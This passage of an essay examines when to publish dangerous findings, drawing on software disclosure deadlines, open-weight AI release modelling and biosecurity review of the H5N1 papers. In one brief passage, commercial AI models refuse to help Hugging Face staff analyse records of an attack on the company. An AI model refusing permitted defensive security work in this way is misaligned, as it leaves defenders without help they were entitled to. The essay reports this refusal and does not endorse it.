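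Shared evidence weakens both the unilateralist's curse and the best remedy for it, which is consulting others. A director who hears the same opinion from five colleagues has learned little if all five read the same memo. Two outsiders with different evidence could help more than another ten insiders.

This problem is easy to overlook when the reviewers are AI agents, since several may be copies of one model. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes two cases from a project in which AI agents looked for software defects. In one, three agents misread the same specification in the same way. In the other, the reviewing agents unanimously dismissed a genuine flaw because they saw no plausible way to trigger it, and an agent with a different task then found one. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but the worst error a release panel could make is to agree unanimously that a dangerous finding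 is harmless.

Discussion can also make people's judgements less independent. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) notes that someone who commits to a judgement before seeing anyone else's can add an independent signal, while early advice may supply knowledge they lack. A panel can get both benefits if members write down their first opinions privately and then talk. This keeps those first opinions independent without letting any member publish alone.

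### If others will find it anyway

A holder who stays silent can't keep the others silent. If four other people hold the bad finding and each follows their own estimate, at least one of them still publishes it half the time, and with nine others this happens 79 per cent of the time. More people may also discover it later. Joseph Rotblat, who kept quiet in 1939 about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments.

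The best measurements of how often separate parties make the same finding come from software. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 software flaws and found that more than one party had reported 12.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system. For both products, more than 60 per cent of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. The true rates are probably higher, because a criminal or spy who finds a flaw has no reason to report it.

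AI seems to have made rediscovery more common. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, described independent groups using language models to find the same flaw while it was still under embargo, the period when only the developers and a few others are supposed to know about it. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, receive more than one report. That is one developer's impression of one project, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2017 figures. Still, the two laboratories that announced cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 had also found them separately.

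When a finding is likely to be rediscovered, the value of keeping it secret depends on who would rediscover it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that if the only people likely to misuse a finding are few and highly capable, researchers can share something easy to rediscover, because those people probably know it already. But if the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy finding can be dangerous, because many of them would never have found it themselves. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that even after a hazard is in print, each further citation makes it easier to find.

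### Who is delayed by withholding?

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) built a welfare model of this question for open-weight AI, meaning AI models whose parameters anyone can download. A laboratory with a dual-use AI model must either keep access controlled, give selected defenders a head start before releasing it publicly, release it at once with safeguards, or release it at once with almost none. Its choice affects sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and scattered defenders.

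If the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for substitutes. They may build their own, use a foreign release or buy access through an intermediary, and attackers may steal one. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time, λ_S for attackers and λ_D for defenders, so the average wait is 1/λ. When λ_S is larger than λ_D, withholding gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders. Commey calls such unequal access "asymmetric proliferation".

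The same assumption shows whom a release would help. By time t, a group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt), so an immediate release raises its chance of having the capability by e^(−λt). These are the results after one year with Commey's baseline rates, which are illustrative, and with opportunistic attackers unable to find any substitute:

| Group | Average wait if the model is withheld | Has a substitute after a year | Added by release |
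|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | No substitute | 0% | 100 points |

Release helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. It can also favour attackers when they are slower than defenders to find substitutes. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release would add 3.7 times as much to the attackers' chances as to the defenders'. A model that is much more useful for attack than for defence can favour attackers even when they find substitutes quickly.

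Withholding works best when sophisticated attackers are slow to find a substitute, many low-skilled people would misuse the model, and released copies, which nobody can recall, would do a lot of damage. It is most likely to do harm when capable attackers already have an equivalent and defenders don't. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a similar problem in July 2026 after an autonomous agent broke into its systems. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack because the records contained real attack commands, so the company's staff completed the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines.

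Commey also ran the model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and nearly unrestricted release in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Narrower ranges cut the share for controlled access to 8 per cent, and wider ones raised it to 32 per cent. The comparison between levels of opportunistic misuse is more informative. Controlled access was best in 2.5 per cent of cases when such misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38 per cent when it was in the highest. The speed of sophisticated attackers mattered less. As they got faster, the share for controlled access fell from 25 per cent to 13 per cent. In this model, the number of amateurs has more influence on whether control is worthwhile,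 although public argument about withholding often concerns hostile states.

The model leaves out some things that could change the answer. It treats the two groups' searches as independent, although one foreign release could supply both on the same day. It treats access as all or nothing. It also assumes the laboratory keeps to whatever date it announces, so it can't show what happens if the laboratory is tempted to change its mind. Nobody has measured the rates. Commey cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that leading open-weight models match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, but the gap between release dates doesn't measure how long a particular attacker needs to get a working substitute.

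*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that the order in which people get access matters more than whether the laboratory releases at all, because handing both sides the same model may leave defenders no safer. Commey agrees that a head start can help, but only if defenders put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do so at rate μ and the head start lasts for time τ, the chance of success is

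μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

Suppose the invented laboratory gives its method to the vendors alone for a year. Repairs take a year on average to reach a plant, and a capable attacker takes a year on average to build a similar method. The chance that a given plant is protected in time is 43 per cent. Keeping the method private for a second year raises that only to 49 per cent. Halving the average repair time without extending the private period raises it to 63 per cent. Commey recommends tying a head start to milestones such as tested repairs and protected systems, since a fixed period can pass without anyone using it.

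## How well do fixed disclosure deadlines work for software flaws?

Software security researchers have long given defenders a head start through coordinated disclosure. They tell the vendor about a flaw privately, allow time for a repair, or patch, and then publish. Many also set a publication date when they send the report, and keep to it even if no patch exists. These deadlines are the most thoroughly tested form of pre-commitment in publishing dangerous findings, with results available for thousands of flaws.

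### From private report to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, passes researchers' reports of software flaws to vendors. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October that year it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. The default is still 45 days, but CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It also negotiates dates with vendors and sometimes decides not to publish.

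Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software from Google and other companies, has a *90+30 policy* that gives a vendor 90 days to get a patch to users. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that people have time to install it. For example, a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team normally publishes anyway.

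A vendor that needs more time can ask for 14 extra days, but only if it commits to releasing the patch by day 104. Publication then comes on day 120, so a patch on day 100 leaves users 20 days to install it instead of 30. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days, and possibly 3 more.

In July 2025 the team also began announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, explains that the maker of a chip or driver may finish a patch long before phone makers pass it on to their customers, and that phone makers can't ask for a patch they don't know about. The announcement is a mild idea hazard, but Willis argues that it helps attackers little, because everyone knows that complex products have flaws.

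### What the deadline changes for a vendor

According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, during which many patches took over six months and some never came. Vendors had little to lose by waiting, because the customers who bore the risk didn't know about it. With a fixed deadline, vendors know when the flaw will become public and have something to lose if they haven't patched it by then.

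A deadline works only if the vendor believes the finder will keep to it. If the finder is likely to relent on day 90, the vendor can offer a good excuse instead of a patch. Project Zero avoids this problem by hardly ever extending its deadlines. It lists 10 extensions among 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of most modern processors, which stayed private for 216 days.

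The 14-day grace period gives extra time to vendors who have nearly finished a fix, but doesn't help those who haven't started. If a vendor declines to fix a reported flaw, Project Zero publishes the report immediately, reasoning that a harmless bug doesn't need to be kept secret. A vendor that dismisses a real danger to avoid work therefore loses the rest of its 90 days.

### The record so far

By July 2025 the team had counted 2,131 flaws under the 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them, or 4.5 per cent, before users had a patch. The two-week grace period it introduced in February 2015 accounts for much of this success. Before then, vendors missed the deadline for 35 of 204 flaws, about 17 per cent. Since then, they have missed the extended deadline for 60 of 1,927, about 3 per cent, but they fixed another 238 during the extra two weeks. They still miss day 90 about 15 per cent of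 the time, and some may now aim for day 104 instead.

Vendors did patch flaws faster for a while. Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, found that they took an average of 67 days to fix flaws reported in 2019 and 52 days for those reported in 2021. Over the three years, Microsoft averaged 83 days and Linux developers averaged 25. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly update schedule slows it down. These averages exclude unfixed flaws, including eight that were past their deadline. The samples are small, and Project Zero's researchers choose their own targets, so some of the improvement may reflect changes in what they examined.

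A bigger weakness is that every flaw in these figures had a deadline, so there is nothing to compare them with. Project Zero mentions one vendor whose response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years, but much else about software security may have changed in that time. The team also understands that some vendors prioritise its reports over those without a deadline. Part of the gain may therefore come from vendors delaying patches for other flaws to fix Project Zero's sooner.

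Arora and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to estimate how publishing a flaw affects a vendor that has not yet released a patch. Publication made the vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For a vendor with a steady 1 per cent chance each day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Open-source developers were faster than vendors who keep their code private, and vendors responded more quickly to severe flaws.

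That result concerns actual publication, whereas a deadline is supposed to work through the threat of publication. It also comes from observing what people chose to publish, so the true effect is smaller if they tended to choose flaws that vendors would have patched quickly anyway. Still, it agrees with Project Zero's experience, and together they are fairly good evidence that deadlines speed up repairs.

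### Harm that nobody has counted

Faster repairs are worthwhile only if they prevent more attacks than the published details cause, and none of these figures measure attacks. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same users if the finder had not published the flaw, and attackers don't report where they learned of it.

Project Zero argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws makes almost no difference to attackers in the short term. It typically publishes one part of an attack that needs several, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found a substitute for the published part. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. The team says opportunistic attackers don't reuse unpatched flaws much more than patched ones, but it gives no counts.

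This argument fits flaws that take a lot of skill to exploit, but others are easier. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that the security company Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analyzed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. They found that when someone published attack code before a patch existed, criminals got a head start and companies were no more urgent about fixing the flaw. Because the sample included only exploited flaws, the analysis can't show how often publication leads to an attack. It also concerns working attack code, which reveals more than a description does.

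Even when a vendor releases a patch on time, most users remain exposed for a while. *The Attack of the Clones* (2015) found that, for the median flaw, at most 14 per cent of vulnerable computers had the patch when attack code appeared. That seems like a reason to keep the details private for longer, but Project Zero argues that attackers quickly work out the flaw by studying the patch, so withholding the description mostly deprives defenders. Defenders also need time to act on the description, and 30 days would be too short for many of the plants in the invented laboratory's case.

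### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

Deadlines rest on the assumption that the recipient could meet them by trying harder. AI has weakened that assumption, particularly for open-source software, whose maintainers may be a few volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects by 22 May 2026 and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week and maintainers produced about 23 patches a week.

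By November, every flaw in the May count was more than 160 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, at least 967 of them, or 61 per cent, had no patch that Anthropic knew of. Some reports were probably false alarms, although outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed. In the invented laboratory's case, a binding deadline reduced harm only if fewer than three in eight vendors missed it. That threshold depends on made-up harm figures, but when most recipients miss a binding deadline, the main result is that flaws are published without patches.

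Anthropic had a 90-day deadline for these reports and didn't fully enforce it. According to *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, in November the company gave maintainers another 30 days to fix serious flaws that were overdue but still private. From 1 January 2027, it will publish any that remain unpatched. The extension was probably better for users than releasing a large batch of unpatched flaws at once, but it also showed maintainers that the deadline could move.

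The main response has been shorter deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the limit from 90 days to 30 for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that Google's team will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

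| Finder | Time allowed for a patch | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Negotiates dates; may decide not to publish |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | Under the 90-day rule, 14 more days if a patch is nearly ready |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 14 more days for maintainers making progress; further changes in unusual cases |
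| OpenAI, 2025 policy | No deadline by default | May publish when it judges that the public interest requires it |

According to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026), the deadline was shortened because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Suppose attackers have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding a flaw. If it takes 90 days to patch, they have a 14 per cent chance of finding it before it is patched. If better tools raise the monthly chance to 20 per cent, the 90-day chance rises to 49 per cent, and a patch within 30 days would reduce it to 20 per cent.

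That benefit depends on the patch arriving. Google Project Zero's public tracker for 2026 shows that vendors had fixed 57 of the year's flaws by 3 November. They fixed 36 of these within 60 days, including 19 within 30 days. A 30-day limit would have come too soon for two-thirds of the 57, unless it had made the vendors work faster. Differences in vendors' resources don't fully explain how quickly they fix flaws. The developers of FreeType, an open-source library for displaying text, fixed each of four flaws within four days. Five of the six overdue flaws on the tracker were in Google's own products. On the 2025 tracker, three flaws in BigWave, another Google product, took about 200 days to fix.

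Google has at least given vendors more than a year to prepare for the 30-day limit, in line with Kydland and Prescott's view that changes to rules should take effect only after a delay.

*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes Anthropic's new limits as targets that the company may adjust. Anthropic usually accepts a maintainer's rating of a flaw's severity, so a maintainer who rates it as medium gets 45 days instead of 30. The company also tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. This protects volunteers, but some flaws then wait at Anthropic before it reports them. A flaw has no deadline until Anthropic reports it, even though attackers may be just as likely to find it before then.

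Outsiders can see part of that queue. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, a string of characters that is computed from the details but doesn't reveal them. If the company later publishes the finding, anyone can check it against the fingerprint. This makes the record hard to alter, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to publish by any set date.

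OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) instead left timelines "open-ended by default", because the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that would take longer to fix properly. Anthropic has also added discretion in one respect. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 the company allowed partners with restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to share their findings outside the programme, which it had previously forbidden.

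A deadline can make a vendor more willing to fix a flaw, but it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to do the work. Other measures aim to reduce the workload. Google now requires stronger proof in its reward programme for open-source bugs, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), because people were submitting AI-generated reports of attacks that didn't work. Anthropic generally has a person check each report and includes a suggested patch where it can. Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* describes CodeMender, an AI agent that writes patches. If such tools become reliable, a 30-day deadline could be realistic for many projects, though maintainers would still have to check the patches and users would still have to install them.

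### A legal deadline in Europe

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for vendors rather than for the people who find flaws. It took effect in December 2024 and applies to makers of digital products sold in the EU. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, they must start reporting flaws in September 2026 and have a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027. As adopted, the Act gives a manufacturer 24 hours to warn the authorities after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and 72 hours to send a fuller report.

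These warnings go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not straight to the public. The Act therefore requires a minimum level of disclosure from companies that would prefer silence, but lets researchers decide when to publish. A flaw that only a friendly researcher has found doesn't trigger the 24-hour duty, so vendors still need another reason to act quickly.

### Which other findings could have a deadline?

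In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare how publication affects attackers and defenders, and warn against carrying the habits of software security into other fields.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It makes the most difference to people skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. How much it helps defenders depends on the same things, and also on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how hard it is to distribute. Defenders of software do well on these points because developers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

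Publication works much less well for other kinds of findings, because it gives attackers something that defenders can't easily counter. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Shevlane and Dafoe also point to viruses that resist vaccines, as HIV has, and to nuclear engineering, where the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

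Shevlane and Dafoe expect many findings in AI to have the same problem, because AI often exploits social habits. When criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, they exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no company can patch. Detecting the fakes may not solve the problem either. Grover's developers, who built it to write fake news articles, found that once its detector had filtered out the articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does less for security in AI than in software. They consider only deliberate misuse, not the wider benefits of open science, so this isn't a complete case for withholding.

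They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should ask what decision the whole field should make, because otherwise each group can cite the others as its reason to publish. This objection doesn't apply to Project Zero's argument for deadlines, because that argument relies on attackers finding flaws for themselves.

A deadline requires both a favourable balance between attack and defence and someone who can supply the remedy and would rather do so than see the finding published. Nobody is in that position for a new virus. If California's health department had set a 90-day limit on withholding its botulinum data, there would have been no vendor to pressure.

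Some AI findings resemble software flaws. If a researcher finds a way around the safeguards of a model that runs on a company's servers, the company can change the model for everyone at once, and a deadline might well speed up the fix. A deadline would help much less with a model people have already downloaded, because the developer can't recall the copies. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 are an even harder case, because a great many organisations have to adopt newer standards to fix them.

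The invented laboratory can sensibly set deadlines for disclosing its list of flaws, with a longer period for plants to install the patches. Setting a publication date for its method wouldn't pressure anyone in particular, and would tell attackers when to expect the method.

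## How well have review boards and journals decided in biology?

Biologists have relied on review rather than the deadlines software researchers set, because nobody can issue a patch for a new virus. For years, review mostly meant that an editor, and occasionally a national board, read a finished manuscript and decided whether to publish it. Two papers on bird flu tested that arrangement in 2011 and 2012.

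### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that can make people severely ill but rarely passes between them. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, each produced modified strains that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier had already announced his result at an influenza conference, and he described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The press reacted with alarm, so the idea hazard had spread before any reviewer ruled on the details.

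The US government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel it had set up in 2005. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* recounts that the board advised withholding key details in December 2011. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Health officials needed to know that it could, but the specifics would let others make such a strain. In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to spread the idea and withhold the data. Grant's *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks* quotes a joint comment by more than 20 members, who had found that the harm of publishing in full "exceeded the benefits of publication".

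The board also wanted people with a legitimate need to receive the missing details. Someone would have had to hold them and decide who qualified. One laboratory was Dutch and one of the journals was international, and according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no authority was both able and willing to do the job. Since 1985, American policy had recognised only open publication and classification, as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out, and classifying work done in ordinary, unclassified laboratories was impractical.

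In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva about the papers. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that the meeting led to a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The same month, according to MDedge, Fouchier told an open meeting that his virus spread less easily and caused less disease than early press reports had suggested. Both authors revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review them again.

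The board met on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. It said publicly that additional information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation" (NSABB 2012). The majority concluded that neither paper now seemed to describe a virus that was both highly harmful and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so neither would enable misuse in the near term. It also saw more benefit in publishing than before, because new field evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance, and it feared that redaction by the United States would damage international cooperation on flu.

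The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper would immediately help anyone planning misuse. They read it as suggesting that his modified viruses were as harmful as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, because viruses in the wild might not evolve as they had in the laboratory and surveillance was too poor to catch a dangerous strain before it spread.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's later, after the Dutch government had made him obtain an export licence to send it to the journal.

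### Why the board changed its mind

*One Study, Two Paths* quotes the explanation of Ken Berns, a board member, that "they couldn't make redaction work". That can't be the whole explanation. The members had written that full publication would do more harm than good. If they had still believed this in March, with redaction impossible, the consistent advice would have been to publish nothing.

So either full publication had come to seem safer or withholding the results had come to seem more harmful, and probably both. The revisions to the papers explain why publication seemed safer. To explain why withholding seemed more harmful, Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, points to a 2011 agreement in which countries promised, after years of debate, to share samples of dangerous flu viruses. The board and the World Health Organization both worried that withholding the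 results would put that agreement at risk. This earlier commitment to openness was not written with these papers in mind, but it limited what the board could comfortably recommend.

The board reversed its decision after receiving new evidence, which could count in favor of discretion. But Michael Osterholm, another member, complained in a letter that the evidence was "one-sided". According to CTV News, he wrote that members heard how useful the findings would be for surveillance but had no briefing on how well existing surveillance worked. If Osterholm was right, the 12 votes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the members all heard the same presentations and the same omission could have misled them all.

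The members also disagreed about a factual question, how dangerous Fouchier's virus was, even after reading the same manuscript and questioning its author. A rule fixed in advance would not have avoided this problem. If it had required redaction for any virus that was both highly harmful and airborne, someone would still have had to decide whether this virus was both.

Advance planning could have provided an organisation to keep the details and vet the people who asked for them. The majority and the dissenters agreed that there was a critical need for one. Because none existed, the board lost the option it had preferred.

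### What the journals agreed in 2003

Journal editors had considered such cases well before the bird flu papers. After the anthrax letters of 2001, scientists and some politicians asked whether published research might help terrorists. The National Academy of Sciences held a workshop on the problem on 9 January 2003, and a group of editors, scientists and officials met separately the next day. That meeting led to the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), which had 32 signatories, including the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*).

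They agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish, "although we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". They also agreed that papers should still contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work, because defences against biological attack depend on research in the same fields. Journals would set up procedures to review papers that raised security concerns. If an editor concluded that a paper's likely harm outweighed its benefit, the authors should change it or the journal should not publish it.

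In Kaplow's terms this is a standard, and a very general one, since it leaves each editor to work out which papers are dangerous and how to find them. Hagmann, in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*, reported that some people at the time suspected the statement was a pre-emptive strike against heavy-handed government regulation. Editors may have sincerely thought that no definition would work and also preferred that the government not try to write one.

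### How often reviewers objected

Between 2005 and July 2016, the government asked the national board to review only six manuscripts. Two were the bird flu papers. Another two, in 2005, concerned the 1918 pandemic flu virus, which scientists had reconstructed. The board supported publication and suggested that the authors say more about the public health benefits. According to the National Academies, *Science* published the reconstruction paper without the board's suggested changes.

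The same year, *PNAS* accepted a mathematical model of an attack on the food supply. A senior health official wrote to the journal to raise concerns, the journal postponed publication, and the two sides met. The Academy's council then decided to publish the paper as originally accepted, with a commentary.

Harris knew of only two manuscripts rejected over the same period because the journal and the authors could not agree on what to remove. One concerned smallpox and was published elsewhere, and the other modelled anthrax attacks. Two papers on the new botulinum toxin appeared without its genetic sequence because the authors agreed to leave it out.

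| Work | What reviewers or officials wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 flu virus, 2005 | Publication, with more on health benefits | Published without the suggested changes |
| Attack on the food supply, 2005 | Health officials raised security concerns | Published as accepted, with a commentary |
| Smallpox | Journal wanted details removed | Rejected, then published elsewhere |
| Anthrax attacks | Journal wanted details removed | Rejected |
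| H5N1 bird flu, 2011–12 | Key details removed, later publication | Published after revision |
| New botulinum toxin, 2013 | Genetic sequence removed | Published without it |

The only cases in which review clearly kept sensitive details out of print were those where the authors agreed to withhold them. The smallpox case resembles the unilateralist's curse because even if a careful editor refuses a paper, the author needs only one other journal to accept it.

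Harris thinks dangerous papers are rare, which would explain why there were only six manuscripts in more than a decade. The National Academies point out that others take the low number as a sign that nobody is identifying the problem papers. Existing figures can't settle this, because no one collects data across journals on how many papers editors reject or alter on these grounds.

Harris cites a 2011 survey of 127 editors at about 292 life-science journals. Eleven said their journal had a written policy on dual-use papers. Nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one, yet nearly three-quarters of the editors agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity. Between 2004 and 2008, British researchers ran seminars for some 3,000 life scientists on four continents and found that very few had considered how others might misuse their work. People who have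 never thought about a danger are unlikely to report it, so the low count is weak evidence of safety.

The people who did review such research mostly had reasons to approve it. Members of a university committee may not want to obstruct a colleague who could later obstruct them, and editors tend to see restrictions as an attack on scientific openness. Harris adds the agencies that pay for research and the national board, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, funds and staffs the board. NIH had also paid for the bird flu studies, according to Collins's *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012). None of this proves that any particular decision was wrong, but an author's bias toward publishing met little resistance. Editors faced with such papers have "almost always opted for full publication", according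 to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, usually after asking for more detail about safety precautions.

Reviewing a finished paper also comes too late to prevent accidents during the research. Many scientists objected to the bird flu experiments because they thought the work itself was unsafe, whether or not it was published. In 2015, US laboratories reported 201 possible releases of the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins, and 908 workers received medical checks or other health services as a result. Nobody fell ill, and nothing spread outside a laboratory.

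### Moving the decision before the experiment

In March 2012 the board urged that reviewers deal with dangerous studies early in the research, well before a manuscript exists. The government had just issued a policy based on that principle, which required federal agencies to review the life-science projects they funded or were considering funding. A second policy, in 2014, gave duties to universities and other institutions. Harris noted that both policies covered only 15 named pathogens and toxins, and that neither applied to institutions without federal money for life sciences.

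The bird flu papers reported gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some of this work on the flu, SARS and MERS viruses. Guidance in 2017 set up a separate review for proposals that might create more dangerous pandemic pathogens. According to NIH, a 2024 policy merged the review schemes into one that covers two categories of research. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy vastly expanded the list of agents and experiments needing review and put substantial new burdens on researchers.

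That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The same week, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement and, in the meantime, a halt to "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In June, NIH announced that it would end support for such work in certain foreign countries, suspend it elsewhere, and accept no requests for exceptions. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, this halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

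### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for research on a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
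2. disrupting protective immunity or the effect of a vaccine
3. making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or large losses in agricultural trade. At least three of the six manuscripts that went to the national board, the two on bird flu and the one on the reconstructed 1918 virus, came from work with an outcome on this list.

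Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must decide whether the project meets or might meet the definition, and attest to the answer in writing. If it might, the scientist and an institutional committee write a first analysis of risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. An official at the institution certifies every application under penalty of law.

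If the agency is interested in funding a project that might meet the definition, the scientist and committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must change the experiment to avoid the prohibited outcomes, since better containment alone isn't enough. A single independent body for the whole government then aims to advise the agency within 90 days. In a public health or agricultural emergency, or for work critical to national security, officials can request a review within 30 days, but the prohibition still applies.

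The system depends heavily on scientists classifying their own work correctly, so the independent body may audit up to 25 per cent of negative declarations each year, chosen at random. At the maximum rate, someone who made one false declaration a year would have a 68 per cent chance of being audited at least once in four years. But the body could audit far fewer. If scientists filed 20,000 negative declarations a year, auditing at the maximum rate would require the body to carry out 5,000 audits as well as review the declared projects.

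The duty continues after funding begins. If a project turns out to meet the definition, the scientist must stop at once and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours. The scientist and the institution can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science funds for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report such a result. Grant agreements will also make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue recipients who obtain its money through false statements.

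All this is much closer to pre-commitment than anything the journals agreed to in 2003. It also helps with the problem Kydland and Prescott described, because a scientist who knows that no agency will fund an experiment has less reason to start it.

The prohibition is fixed in advance, but deciding which projects it covers is partly a matter of judgement. The government calls the policy a shift from lists to a "risk-based approach", and Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, likewise contrasts it with earlier rules built around a short list of pathogens. Reviewers must decide case by case whether a project could have significant consequences for society and, according to a footnote, should weigh these consequences against any contribution to treatments or vaccines.

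The policy also does not bind the government very firmly. It is the fifth such framework in 14 years, and a later administration could replace it, as this one replaced the previous framework. Scientists therefore have to plan for a five-year ban even though the rules may change before it would end.

### What remains for journals

The US government mostly makes suggestions about publication, and editors can ignore them without breaking any rule. Journals "should consider establishing review procedures" for papers on research that might meet the definition, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. Authors must describe the precautions they took if a journal asks.

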